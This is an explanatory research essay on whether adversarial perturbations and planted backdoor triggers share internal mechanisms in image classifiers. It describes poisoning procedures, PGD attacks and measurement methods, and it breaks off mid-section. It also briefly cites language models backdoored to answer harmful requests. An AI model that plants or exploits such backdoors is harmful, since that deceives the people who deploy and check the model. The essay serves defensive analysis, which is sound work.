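# Do adversarial perturbations activate the same internal mechanism as backdoor triggers in image classifiers?

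## What adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers are

An image classifier is a neural network that uses the pixels of a picture to assign it to one class from a fixed list. Attackers can make it choose the wrong class in two ways, which researchers have mostly treated as separate problems. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat. One attacker uses the network's weights to compute a faint layer of noise, called an adversarial perturbation. Adding the noise to the photograph produces an adversarial example, which the network labels "airplane". Another attacker, who tampered with the training data before the network was trained, pastes a small coloured square, called a backdoor trigger, into a corner of the same photograph. The network also labels this triggered image "airplane".

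Adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers can cause errors that look identical in a classifier's output. The internal processes behind these errors may be unrelated, since many different patterns of activity can produce the same label. But the perturbation may also activate the same process that the backdoor attacker planted. This matters for defense because, if the attacks share a process, a tool against one would also work somewhat against the other.

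### From pixels to class scores

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early and much-copied study of backdoors, write the computation at layer i as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here a₀ is the picture as a list of pixel values. The weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ are numbers learned during training, and φ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry separately. The list aᵢ holds the layer's activations, one for each neuron. After the last hidden layer, the softmax function converts a final weighted sum into one score per class. The scores are positive and add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

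Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on a small region of the layer below, and all neurons in a channel share one set of weights, called a filter, which detects a local pattern anywhere in the picture. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into square patches and pass information between them. In both designs, a picture produces activations at every layer, so researchers can compare two altered pictures at layers well before the output. Most of the tests start from the activation displacement, which is the change in activations that an alteration causes at a given layer.

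### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights, so anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed pictures, whereas an adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss.

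Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a search inside a set of permitted changes. In the usual version no pixel value may move by more than a limit ε in either direction. Their standard search, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct class, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small step α. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

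A common limit is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit throughout its adversarial experiments and describes the range as imperceptible.

The update above is an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct class and accepts whatever wrong class results. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) writes the aim as maximising L(x + r, y) over perturbations r smaller than ε, without specifying a wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class and the search lowers the loss for it, so the update replaces y with the chosen class and the plus sign with a minus. If an untargeted search on a backdoored network keeps ending in the class that the backdoor's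 author chose, something in the network is causing it to end there. A targeted search that ends in the same class doesn't show this, because it was set up to reach that class.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same picture, in one test 100,000 times. The runs reached almost the same loss, but their solutions were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. A picture therefore has many roughly equivalent adversarial perturbations. If these have anything in common with a backdoor trigger, it is more likely to appear in the classifier's activations than in the pixels.

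### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The attacker first chooses a trigger and a target class, the label that triggered images should receive. In Gu and colleagues' procedure, the attacker then poisons the training data: they copy a random share of the training pictures, stamp the trigger on the copies, label them as the target class, and add them to the training set. The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that carry the trigger. After the network has trained on this mixture, the attacker can stamp the trigger on a new picture from another class, and the network will assign it to the target class. The network still labels pictures without the trigger correctly, so a user who checks accuracy on ordinary test data finds nothing wrong.

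When an attacker relabels the poisoned pictures, the new labels are the main reason the network learns the trigger. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) points out that a network that must give two different labels to pictures of the same class can separate them only by the trigger. The paper's own attack leaves the labels alone and alters only pictures that already belong to the target class. The network then has to learn that the added signal is sufficient for that class but not necessary, which is harder. On handwritten digits, the attack weakened rapidly once fewer than a fifth of the target class's pictures carried the signal.

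A backdoor is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked pictures from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. The ASR can be very high even when the backdoor has little effect on clean pictures or when few training pictures are poisoned. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a target digit. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of pictures, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) achieved an ASR above 90% on a face recognition network with about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000. However, some of the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues examined reached an ASR of only 40–70% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

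In at least one network, the backdoor mechanism can be traced to identifiable neurons. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that were active only when a sticker-sized trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. To test whether these three groups mattered, the researchers multiplied their input weights by 20 and then retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, as a user adapting the network might. Compared with retraining alone, the multiplication lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and lowered accuracy on clean signs less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

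In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) planted a backdoor that responds to a slight warping of the picture, then removed neurons, starting with those that responded least to clean pictures. Removing neurons never disabled the backdoor while preserving ordinary accuracy. A search for a few dedicated neurons would have missed this backdoor, which is one reason to look for a backdoor direction, the average shift in activations that a trigger causes across a whole layer.

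### The triggers that recur in the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from eight kinds of trigger, which differ in how much of the image they alter and how easily a person can see them.

| Trigger | What the attacker does to the picture | Extent | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pastes in a fixed patch, such as a coloured square | One spot | Visible |
| TrojanNN | Pastes in a patch whose pattern comes from optimisation on the network | One area | Visible |
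| Blended | Mixes in a second image, such as a cartoon | Whole picture | Faint, but visible to trained viewers |
| SIG | Adds sinusoidal stripes | Whole picture | Faint, but visible to trained viewers |
| WaNet | Warps the picture along a fixed, smooth field | Whole picture | Hard to see |
| BPP | Reduces the number of colour levels | Whole picture | Hard to see |
| SSBA | Adds a faint pattern that an encoder network computes from the picture and a secret text | Whole picture, different for each image | Hard to see |
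| Input-Aware | Adds a pattern that a generator network produces | Different for each image | Visible |

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) introduce the BPP trigger in *BppAttack* and concede that a defender could look for it by checking colour depth. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) describe in *SoK* how SSBA's encoder hides attacker-chosen text in each picture.

The entries on visibility rest partly on a small experiment by Nguyen and Tran. After explaining how each attack works, they asked 40 people to pick out the triggered images from a mix of 25 traffic-sign pictures and their triggered copies. The participants mistook triggered images for genuine ones 8.7% of the time for patches, 1.4% for Blended, 2.7% for SIG and 38.6% for WaNet, where guessing would give 50%. Barni and colleagues had called their SIG stripes almost invisible, so much depends on whether the viewer knows what to look for.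 Although the experiment covers only one dataset and Nguyen and Tran were comparing their own method, WaNet, with its rivals, the gap between WaNet and the rest is wide.

A trigger's visibility matters because PGD can change each pixel value only by a limited amount. A white patch on a dark background changes values by up to 255 levels. Blended computes α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the picture, k the overlay and α the mixing ratio, so at α = 0.2 a value can shift by up to 51 levels. The stripes that Barni and colleagues added to traffic signs had an amplitude of 20. A PGD attack limited to 8 levels per value cannot reproduce any of these triggers at full strength. It has a better chance of imitating a fainter trigger, which Karayalçin and colleagues give as the reason PGD might exploit stealthy triggers more readily than visible ones.

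The argument is rough, because the limit ε does not measure how visible a change is. A slight warp can move a sharp edge and change the values along it by far more than 8 levels without anyone noticing. A perturbation also does not have to reproduce the trigger to activate whatever detects it. Nguyen and Tran found that a network poisoned only with warped pictures had learned to respond to small pixel artefacts of the warping, and a search for patterns that produced the target class turned up a few scattered dots. To tie the backdoor to the warp itself, they had to add training pictures with other, random warps and correct labels. A backdoored network can therefore detect something other than the pattern its attacker intended.

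### Why a shared mechanism would be surprising

An attacker inserts a backdoor during training, whereas an adversarial weakness is already present when an honest training run ends, and someone finds it afterwards. Gu and colleagues wrote that adversarial inputs resemble bugs in non-malicious models, while poisoning introduces something new. They expected backdoors to survive even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties specially.

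A backdoor attacker also fixes the trigger in advance and uses it on every picture, while PGD computes a new perturbation for each one. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with glasses. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with adversarial glasses, but had to design a separate pair for each wearer. With a backdoor, anyone can put on the same shop-bought pair and pass as the target person. However, SSBA and Input-Aware triggers look different on every picture, although a fixed rule generates them, and some adversarial perturbations, called universal, work on many pictures.

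The two attacks could still share a mechanism, because both differences concern how an attack is created. The adversarial search runs on the trained network, so it can exploit whatever the network learned in training. If poisoning has made the network sensitive to changes that push inputs towards the target class, a search that follows gradients towards any misclassification may well find that sensitivity.

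### Backdoored networks and clean networks

An adversarial perturbation can share a mechanism with a backdoor trigger only in a network where someone has planted a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested two networks on traffic signs with a yellow square added. The square reduced the cleanly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. In a network they had poisoned to mislabel signs with the square, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. Nearly all of the trigger's effect therefore comes from the poisoned training.

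In a backdoored network, researchers can test whether a perturbation computed on that network produces the same activations as the trigger, and whether those activations cause the error. A clean network has no planted trigger to compare against, so researchers can only ask whether adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that the network learned from ordinary data and that act much like a planted trigger. These patterns are sometimes called natural backdoors. A positive answer for backdoored networks would not carry over to clean ones, because poisoning changes the weights and therefore the gradients, so PGD can find quite different perturbations for the same cat image in the two networks.

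## How shared activity inside a network is tested

Researchers can look for a shared mechanism in four ways. In order of increasing strength, they can show that:

1. the network gives an adversarial example and a triggered image the same class;
2. the features of the two images, meaning their activations in a layer near the output, lie close together;
3. the perturbation and the trigger displace the activations in the same direction, layer by layer;
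4. removing the backdoor direction from the network undoes both errors.

A toy network with three features, h1, h2 and h3, shows how these tests can disagree. Its cat score is h1, its score for the target class "airplane" is h2 + h3, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. h2 responds to ordinary signs of an airplane, such as wings, and poisoned training has made h3 respond to the trigger.

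| Image | Features (h1, h2, h3) | Cat score | Airplane score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Triggered cat | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial example A | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial example B | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial example C | (0.5, 1, 3) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Real airplane | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

A, B and C are perturbed copies of the clean cat image. A raises the trigger feature h3, B raises the airplane feature h2, and C raises both. All three also lower the cat feature h1, because weakening the evidence for "cat" helps an attack too.

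### The same class

The network labels A, B and C "airplane", as it does the triggered cat, so we can't tell from the label which of them use the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that even a high success rate for attacks aimed at a backdoored network's target class doesn't show that the attacks exploited the backdoor.

A network can give two images the same label even though their activations differ. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) compares triggered images with real images of the target class. A real image has the features that the network learned for that class, while a triggered image has features of its original class plus the trigger. A simple clustering algorithm could separate the two groups by their activations in the last hidden layer.

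### Features that lie close together

The usual distance between two feature lists is the square root of the summed squared differences. In the toy network, the distances from the triggered cat are 1.4 for A, 3.0 for the clean cat, and 3.7 for B. Distance gives the right answer for A and B, since A is closer to the triggered cat than the clean cat is and B is farther away. But C, at a distance of 1.8, also looks close, although its raised airplane feature would be enough to cause the error without h3.

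Feature distance also mixes the effect of an attack with the effects of everything else in the picture. Two photographs of similar cats may have similar features before anyone alters them, and they may share features that don't affect the class scores. Niu and colleagues compared features this way in convolutional networks. Karayalçin and colleagues object that the comparison leaves out the rest of the network, where the two attacks might produce similar features in different ways.

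Researchers often present such comparisons as t-SNE plots. t-SNE maps points with many coordinates onto two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. Earlier proofs guarantee that the plot will show round, well-separated clusters when the data contain them. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a plot can also show two distinct clusters when all the original points are almost equally far apart. In the paper's experiments on real and synthetic data, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside the main clusters. A plot in which adversarial examples sit among triggered images may therefore hide a large gap between them.

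Even an accurate measure of the distance between activations can't establish causation, because it only describes activations the network has already produced. To test whether the shared part causes the error, a researcher has to change that part and see whether the predicted label changes.

### Displacements that point the same way

A comparison of displacements removes much of the influence of the original picture. Write aₗ(x) for the activations of image x at layer l, and xᵢ′ for the triggered copy of xᵢ. Over N pairs, the backdoor direction is

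rₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ aₗ(xᵢ′) − aₗ(xᵢ) ]

Karayalçin and colleagues use this definition. Abad and colleagues subtract the mean clean activations from the mean triggered activations, which gives the same result for paired images, and then scale the difference to length one. Without pairs, researchers can subtract the two means, as *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) does for a defense that acts while the network is in use. This works if the trigger causes a roughly consistent shift and the differences between individual images average out. If one set contains more dogs than the other, though, the estimated direction will also include some difference between dogs and other classes.

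For an adversarial example x*, the displacement is vₗ = aₗ(x*) − aₗ(x). Its cosine similarity with the backdoor direction is

cos(vₗ, rₗ) = (vₗ · rₗ) / (‖vₗ‖ ‖rₗ‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Dividing by both vectors' lengths removes their effect on the cosine. In the toy network, the backdoor direction is (2, 0, 3) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 3). A's displacement is (−1, 0, 2), so its cosine is 6 / (√5 × 3), or 0.89. B's displacement is (−1.5, 1.5, 0), so its cosine is 0, and the cosine correctly separates A from B.

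Cosine similarity does not measure how far the activations move. A perturbation that raised h3 by only 0.1 and changed nothing else would have a cosine of 1 with the backdoor direction, but the network would still label the image "cat". A study should therefore also report the size of the shift along that direction.

The averaging in rₗ can cause the opposite mistake. Some triggers, such as those in the Input-Aware attack, differ from image to image, and their displacements may partly cancel when averaged. An adversarial example could then match the trigger's effect on one image and still have a low cosine with the average. To check for this, a researcher can measure how closely the displacement of each triggered image aligns with the average.

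### Adding and removing the backdoor direction

Steering changes a network's activations while it processes an image. Researchers add rₗ to aₗ(x) on clean images and count how many the network then assigns to the target class. On triggered images, they subtract rₗ and count how many return to their original label. Abad and colleagues gradually increased the shift along this direction for 100 images in a convolutional network with a BadNets trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100% as the shift approached the size of the one the trigger causes.

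Such a result shows that moving along the backdoor direction is enough to produce the target class, but not that only the trigger uses this direction or that other directions would fail. For example, adding (0, 3, 0) to the toy network's activations for the clean cat image also produces "airplane", through the ordinary airplane feature.

Subtraction can be misleading when the image is an adversarial example. Subtracting (0, 0, 3) from B gives (0.5, 1.5, −3) and an airplane score of −1.5, so the network returns to "cat". B does not activate h3, but the subtraction still lowers the airplane score. The same subtraction also makes the network label the real airplane "cat". Karayalçin and colleagues raise the possibility that, in their own late-layer results, subtracting the direction simply stops the network from ever predicting the target class.

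Ablation avoids this by removing only what is present along the direction. For a weight matrix W that writes its output into the layer, the new weights are

W_new = W − r rᵀW

where r has length one. The row vector rᵀW gives the amount that W writes along r, and multiplying by r turns this amount back into a contribution to the layer, which the formula subtracts. Since rᵀr = 1, rᵀW_new = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the new weights write nothing along r. The length matters. With the unscaled (0, 0, 3), rᵀr would be 9, and the formula would reverse the h3 contribution and multiply it by eight instead of removing it.

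After scaling, the toy network's direction is (0, 0, 1), so ablating it sets h3 to zero for every image. The triggered cat becomes (2, 0, 0) and A becomes (1, 0, 0). The network now labels both "cat", which shows that the trigger and A both depend on h3. B stays at (0.5, 1.5, 0) and the network still labels it "airplane", so B does not depend on h3.

C shows why ablation is a stricter test than cosine similarity. Its displacement, (−1.5, 1, 3), has a cosine of 0.86 with the backdoor direction, almost as high as A's. But setting h3 to zero lowers C's airplane score from 4 to 1, which is still above its cat score of 0.5, so the label doesn't change. The backdoor feature contributed to C's airplane score but wasn't necessary for the label. Reporting changes in the scores as well as the labels would reveal this partial contribution.

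For vision transformers, Karayalçin and colleagues chose one direction per network, from the layer where the effect of steering increased most over the previous layer. They removed it from the initial embedding and from every attention and feed-forward output matrix, which restored the original class of many triggered images. To test whether adversarial perturbations depend on the same direction, a researcher would take adversarial examples computed on the original network and run them through the altered one. New examples wouldn't test this, because PGD could find a different weakness in the altered weights. A perturbation may also stop working just because the weights have changed, so it helps to repeat the test with an unrelated direction removed instead.

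### Why directions are better than neurons in transformers

Researchers can also test whether both attacks activate the same neurons, instead of comparing directions. This is reasonable in a convolutional network, where the non-linear function acts on each channel separately and a channel often has a recognisable role. Even in these networks, a single neuron may explain little.

Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford, tested individual filters in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. They ran the network on an adversarial example but replaced one filter's activations with those from the clean image, a method called activation patching. If D is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, the effect of the replacement is

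(D_patched − D_adversarial) / (D_clean − D_adversarial)

A value of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the clean result. The most influential filter for each image had an average effect of about 0.2, and 184 different filters ranked first across 256 images. When all 256 attacks aimed at the same class, 87 different filters still ranked first. These tests revealed no common "adversarial neuron", but the network had no backdoor, so the experiment did not measure overlap with a trigger.

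In a transformer, variation between images is not the only problem, because features need not align with individual neurons. Each block adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and later blocks take weighted sums of its entries, so a feature can be any combination of them. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would give a network that computes the same function with different individual neurons. A stream with d entries may also represent more than d features, whose directions then have to overlap. Karayalçin and colleagues give this lack of alignment as their reason for preferring directions to sets of backdoor neurons.

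Rotating the toy network shows how counting active neurons can mislead. The rotation replaces h2 and h3 with two new units, u = (h2 + h3)/√2 and w = (h3 − h2)/√2. The trigger now changes u and w by 2.12 each, while B changes them by 1.06 and −1.06. Anyone counting active neurons would conclude that B and the trigger use the same pair, even though their directions are still at right angles, with a cosine of 0.

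### The target-class effect

Directions can also mislead if researchers measure them too close to the output. In the toy network, the trigger changes the cat and airplane scores by (0, 3), and B changes them by (−1.5, 1.5). The cosine between these changes is 0.71, although it was 0 when measured on the three features. A's cosine with the trigger is 0.89 in both places. The airplane score adds h2 and h3, so it doesn't show which of them rose.

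This is the target-class effect, in which two inputs produce similar activations only because the network gives both the same class. Late layers prepare the final decision, so they tend to merge different kinds of evidence for the same label. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents an extreme form of this across many datasets and network designs. When training continues after the network stops making errors on its training images, the last-layer activations of each class converge towards their average, and the class averages become equally spaced.

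In a fully collapsed network, each class would occupy a single point in the last layer. A successful trigger would move a cat image from the cat point to the airplane point, and any adversarial perturbation that made the network classify the cat as an airplane would produce the same displacement, whatever happened in earlier layers. The backdoor direction is an average over many original classes, so its cosine with the displacement from any one class would be below 1. For K equally common classes, it would be √(K / (2(K − 1))), which is about 0.75 for ten classes and 0.71 for a hundred. For adversarial examples that moved between two classes other than airplane, the cosine would be 0. A last-layer cosine of 0.7 for examples that moved to the backdoor's target class and 0 for those that moved between other classes would therefore be no evidence that triggers and perturbations share a route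 through the network.

Real networks only approach this limit, since triggered images and real images of the target class still form separate clusters. Adversarial examples behave somewhat as the idealised picture predicts. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that small perturbations make images "leap" from one class's position to another's in the late features. Earlier layers kept the classes more reliably arranged, even for perturbed images. Similarity between an adversarial example and a triggered image in those earlier layers is therefore harder to attribute to the final label.

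In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with two backdoors, each of which made the model answer harmful requests. The two triggers shifted the model's activations in similar directions. This could have been because the answers were similar, so in one model the researchers looked for requests where the triggers led to clearly different answers. The shifts remained similar in the middle and later layers, but only 4 of 99 requests met this condition.

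Iwahana and colleagues also tested whether two backdoors had similar effects inside the model only because they produced similar answers. They used a gradient-based search, much as PGD does for images, to find a text suffix that also made the model answer harmful requests. In 16 cases, the suffix and both triggers led to closely matching answers. The two triggers' effects inside the model were still more similar to each other than to the suffix's, so matching outputs did not fully explain the similarity. The samples are small, and different internal processes may converge more in a classifier that outputs one label than in a model that writes whole answers.

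### Controls for a sound study

A study of image classifiers needs several comparisons before it can attribute similar activations to the backdoor:

- Adversarial examples that reach other classes show how much any perturbation of the same kind agrees with the backdoor direction. This baseline can be high. In the first layer of a 100-class transformer with a Blended trigger, Karayalçin and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.51 for examples that reached other classes. Examples that reached the target class averaged only 0.35, though there were just seven of them. A value of 0.35 would look like overlap if nobody had measured the other group.

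- A clean network of the same design, trained without the trigger, shows what poisoning has added. Abad and colleagues confirmed that their triggers do little to clean networks, but a full control would also attack such a network and compare the displacements. The clean network may have natural backdoors of its own, which can be hard to detect. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering rated many sets of entirely clean images as more suspicious than sets that contained samples of these backdoors.

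- Real images of the target class reveal the ordinary route to that label. In the toy network, moving from the clean cat to the real airplane gives the displacement (−2, 2, 0). B's cosine with this direction is 1, while A's is only 0.32, so B imitates an airplane and A mostly doesn't. Real target images are also a check on steering and ablation. If the network can no longer recognise them, the intervention has removed the class along with the backdoor. Overall accuracy could easily hide this, because losing one of a hundred equally common classes costs at most one percentage point.

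- Measurements at early as well as late layers show where any similarity begins. A similarity that appears only just before the output may be no more than the target-class effect, while one that appears in the middle layers, and only for examples that reach the target class, is harder to explain that way. A low value in the first layers is less informative, especially in transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues compared adversarial examples using only the class token, an extra element that gathers information from the image patches for the final prediction. Steering this token had little effect in early layers, probably because the information about the trigger was still in the patches.

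## Untargeted attacks on backdoored convolutional networks

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Mu, Niu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on backdoored networks and found that the networks assigned the resulting images to the backdoor's target class far more often than to any other. They concluded that adversarial examples and triggered images activate "the same subset of DNN [deep neural network] neurons". Niu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, extended the experiments in 2024 and concluded slightly more cautiously that the two kinds of image "tend to" activate the same neurons.

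The finding about classes is well supported, but the evidence for the conclusion about neurons is much weaker. It is mainly a comparison of distances between features in the last convolutional layer.

### The networks and the attacks

The experiments used three image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and airplanes. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The third dataset was ten classes drawn at random from ImageNet, a much larger collection, at 224 × 224 pixels. All the 2024 networks were versions of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers.

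Niu and colleagues planted five types of backdoor: BadNets, Blended, SIG, Input-Aware and WaNet. On CIFAR-10, each had an attack success rate of about 99% or more, while the networks still classified 94–95% of clean images correctly. The preprint's main experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%. Most networks had a single target class. Others had an "all-to-all" backdoor, in which triggered images from class 0 were meant to be classified as class 1, those from class 1 as class 2, and so on.

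The researchers then ran untargeted attacks on the backdoored networks and on clean ones. Their main experiments limited the perturbation's l2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, instead of the change to each pixel value. An l2 limit lets a perturbation imitate a patch trigger more closely, because it can concentrate large changes in a small area. For example, shifting all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74. An attack with the same l2 limit could instead turn a single pixel from black to white, which a limit of 8/255 per value would prevent.

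Niu and colleagues report the same results with a limit on each pixel value and with the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, but they give no figures for either check. Mu and colleagues set the perturbation parameters separately for each backdoor, so a stronger result for one trigger than for another may be partly due to a stronger attack.

### Which classes the attacks reach

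In the 2024 paper's main example, the backdoor's target was class 0 of CIFAR-10. The researchers attacked 10,000 images, and the backdoored network assigned more than 40% of the adversarial examples to class 0. A clean network spread them almost evenly across the ten classes, which would put about 10% in each.

Class 0 might simply be easy to reach, so the researchers also trained networks with each of the other classes as the target. With a WaNet trigger on CIFAR-10, the target class was the most common wrong class for all ten choices of target, and its share was always above 40% in the 2022 preprint.

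Mu, Niu and colleagues (2023) reported exact shares for two more groups of ten networks in a supplement to the conference version of *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Each network in a group had a different target class.

| Backdoor and images | Share reaching the target class | Average | Share reaching each other class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
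| WaNet, ten ImageNet classes | 29–51% | 41% | 1–12% | 7% |
| Blended with a picture of a dog, CIFAR-10 | 25–32% | 29% | 4–12% | 8% |

These figures allow a better comparison than a clean network does, because every class is the target in one network and an ordinary class in nine others. Some classes receive more adversarial examples than others whatever the backdoor. Among the ImageNet classes, class 1 received about 2% of adversarial examples when another class was the target and 29% when it was the target itself. Class 5's share rose from about 11% to 48% in the same comparison. The target class had the largest share in all 20 networks, so neither chance nor these differences between classes can explain the pattern.

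This preference is far from complete. The Blended networks assigned well under 40% of adversarial examples to the target class, and in 19 of the 20 networks most adversarial examples went to other classes. Triggers are much more reliable. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet trigger sent 99.5% of images to the target class. So for many images, the attack found an easier error than the one the backdoor produces.

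Poisoning also changes the number of training images per class, which could produce a preference for the target class even if adversarial perturbations and triggers share no mechanism. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. If an attacker relabels a random tenth of the training set as one target class, that class has about 9,500 images and each other class about 4,500. A network that has seen one label about twice as often as the others may default to it when an attack weakens the evidence for the correct class. The clean network was trained on classes of equal size, so comparing it with the backdoored network can't separate this explanation from one that involves the trigger.

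In the all-to-all networks, each class loses about as many training images as it gains, so the classes stay about equal in size. Mu and colleagues still found that adversarial examples most often received the label that the backdoor assigned to their original class. An excess of one label cannot cause this, because each original class has a different target. A useful further control would be a network trained on clean images with one class twice as large as the rest, to show how much of the preference in the single-target networks comes from class size.

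The target class also dominated on traffic signs. Mu and colleagues used WaNet as the trigger and tested first 15 of the GTSRB classes, then all 43. An even spread over 43 classes would give each about 2%, so a preference for one class is even easier to see than on CIFAR-10.

Planting a backdoor therefore changes which class untargeted attacks tend to reach, at least in convolutional networks with strong backdoors and a modest number of classes. This may not hold everywhere, since neither Karayalçin and colleagues nor Abad and colleagues found the same preference in the networks they tested. We also can't tell from the predicted label alone whether a perturbation reached the target class through the backdoor, as the toy network showed.

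### How close the features are

To look inside the network, Niu and colleagues took features from the last convolutional layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. Let x̃′ be an adversarial example computed on the backdoored network, x̃ one computed on the clean network from the same image, and xᵗ the triggered copy of that image. The researchers compared two distances:

D_trigger = ‖f(x̃′) − f(xᵗ)‖

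D_benign = ‖f(x̃′) − f(x̃)‖

Here f gives the features and the bars denote the usual distance. If D_trigger is smaller, the backdoored network's adversarial example is more similar to the triggered image than to the clean network's adversarial example. For CIFAR-10, the distances come from 10,000 randomly chosen images.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: D_trigger | CIFAR-10: D_benign | GTSRB: D_trigger | GTSRB: D_benign |
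|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| SIG | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blended | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Input-Aware | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

On CIFAR-10, D_trigger is between a third and a half of D_benign for every backdoor. On the traffic signs, it is less than a quarter of D_benign for SIG and Blended, but about three quarters for BadNets and Input-Aware. BadNets and Input-Aware use the most visible triggers of the five, so the traffic sign results would fit the idea that small perturbations imitate faint triggers more easily, but the CIFAR-10 results don't show the same division.

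It is unclear which network produced the features of x̃, and each possibility causes a problem. Elsewhere in the paper, Niu and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the clean network and f(x; θ′) for the backdoored one, but they leave the weights out of the distance formulas.

Suppose first that the clean network extracted the features of x̃ and the backdoored network extracted the rest. The distance then compares two lists whose entries need not correspond, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. In the toy network, adversarial example A had the features (1, 0, 2). A second network that did the same calculations but listed h2 and h3 in the opposite order would give A the features (1, 2, 0). The distance between these lists is 2.8, although the image and the calculations are the same. D_benign could be large for this reason alone, so it would not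 measure how the adversarial examples differ.

If the backdoored network extracted all the features, the entries would correspond, but x̃ is a perturbation designed for a different network and may fail to fool this one. If it fails, its features would stay near those of the original class, while the features of x̃′ and xᵗ have moved away from them. D_benign would then partly measure the difference between a successful attack and a failed one.

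The 2022 preprint instead defined D_benign as the distance from the triggered image to the clean network's adversarial example, so both distances were measured from the triggered image. This comes closer to testing whether adversarial examples computed on the backdoored network lie nearer to triggered images than other adversarial examples do. They did for all five backdoors on CIFAR-10, but the size of the difference varied widely. For WaNet, the distance was 15.85 for the backdoored network's adversarial examples and 48.13 for the clean network's, a reduction of two-thirds. For BadNets, the distances were 85.11 and 102.58, a reduction of 17%. The preprint's formulas also leave out the weights, so the doubt about the networks remains.

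A more useful baseline would be the distance between the backdoored network's features for a triggered image and its features for the clean original. In the toy network, this baseline separated A, which used the trigger feature, from B, which didn't. It doesn't require a second network, and neither paper's tables include it.

Niu and colleagues also present a t-SNE plot of CIFAR-10 features, in which many adversarial examples form a belt close to the triggered images. They describe adversarial examples, triggered images and real images of the target class as lying together. Besides the general weaknesses of t-SNE plots, this one has the problem that the real images lie in the same area even though they contain no trigger. The plot therefore shows that all three groups resemble the target class, which they would do even if different mechanisms produced the resemblance.

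### From similar features to the same neurons

The last convolutional layer is poorly suited to testing for a shared mechanism because the target-class effect is strongest near the output. A rough calculation shows how much of the difference in distances this effect could produce.

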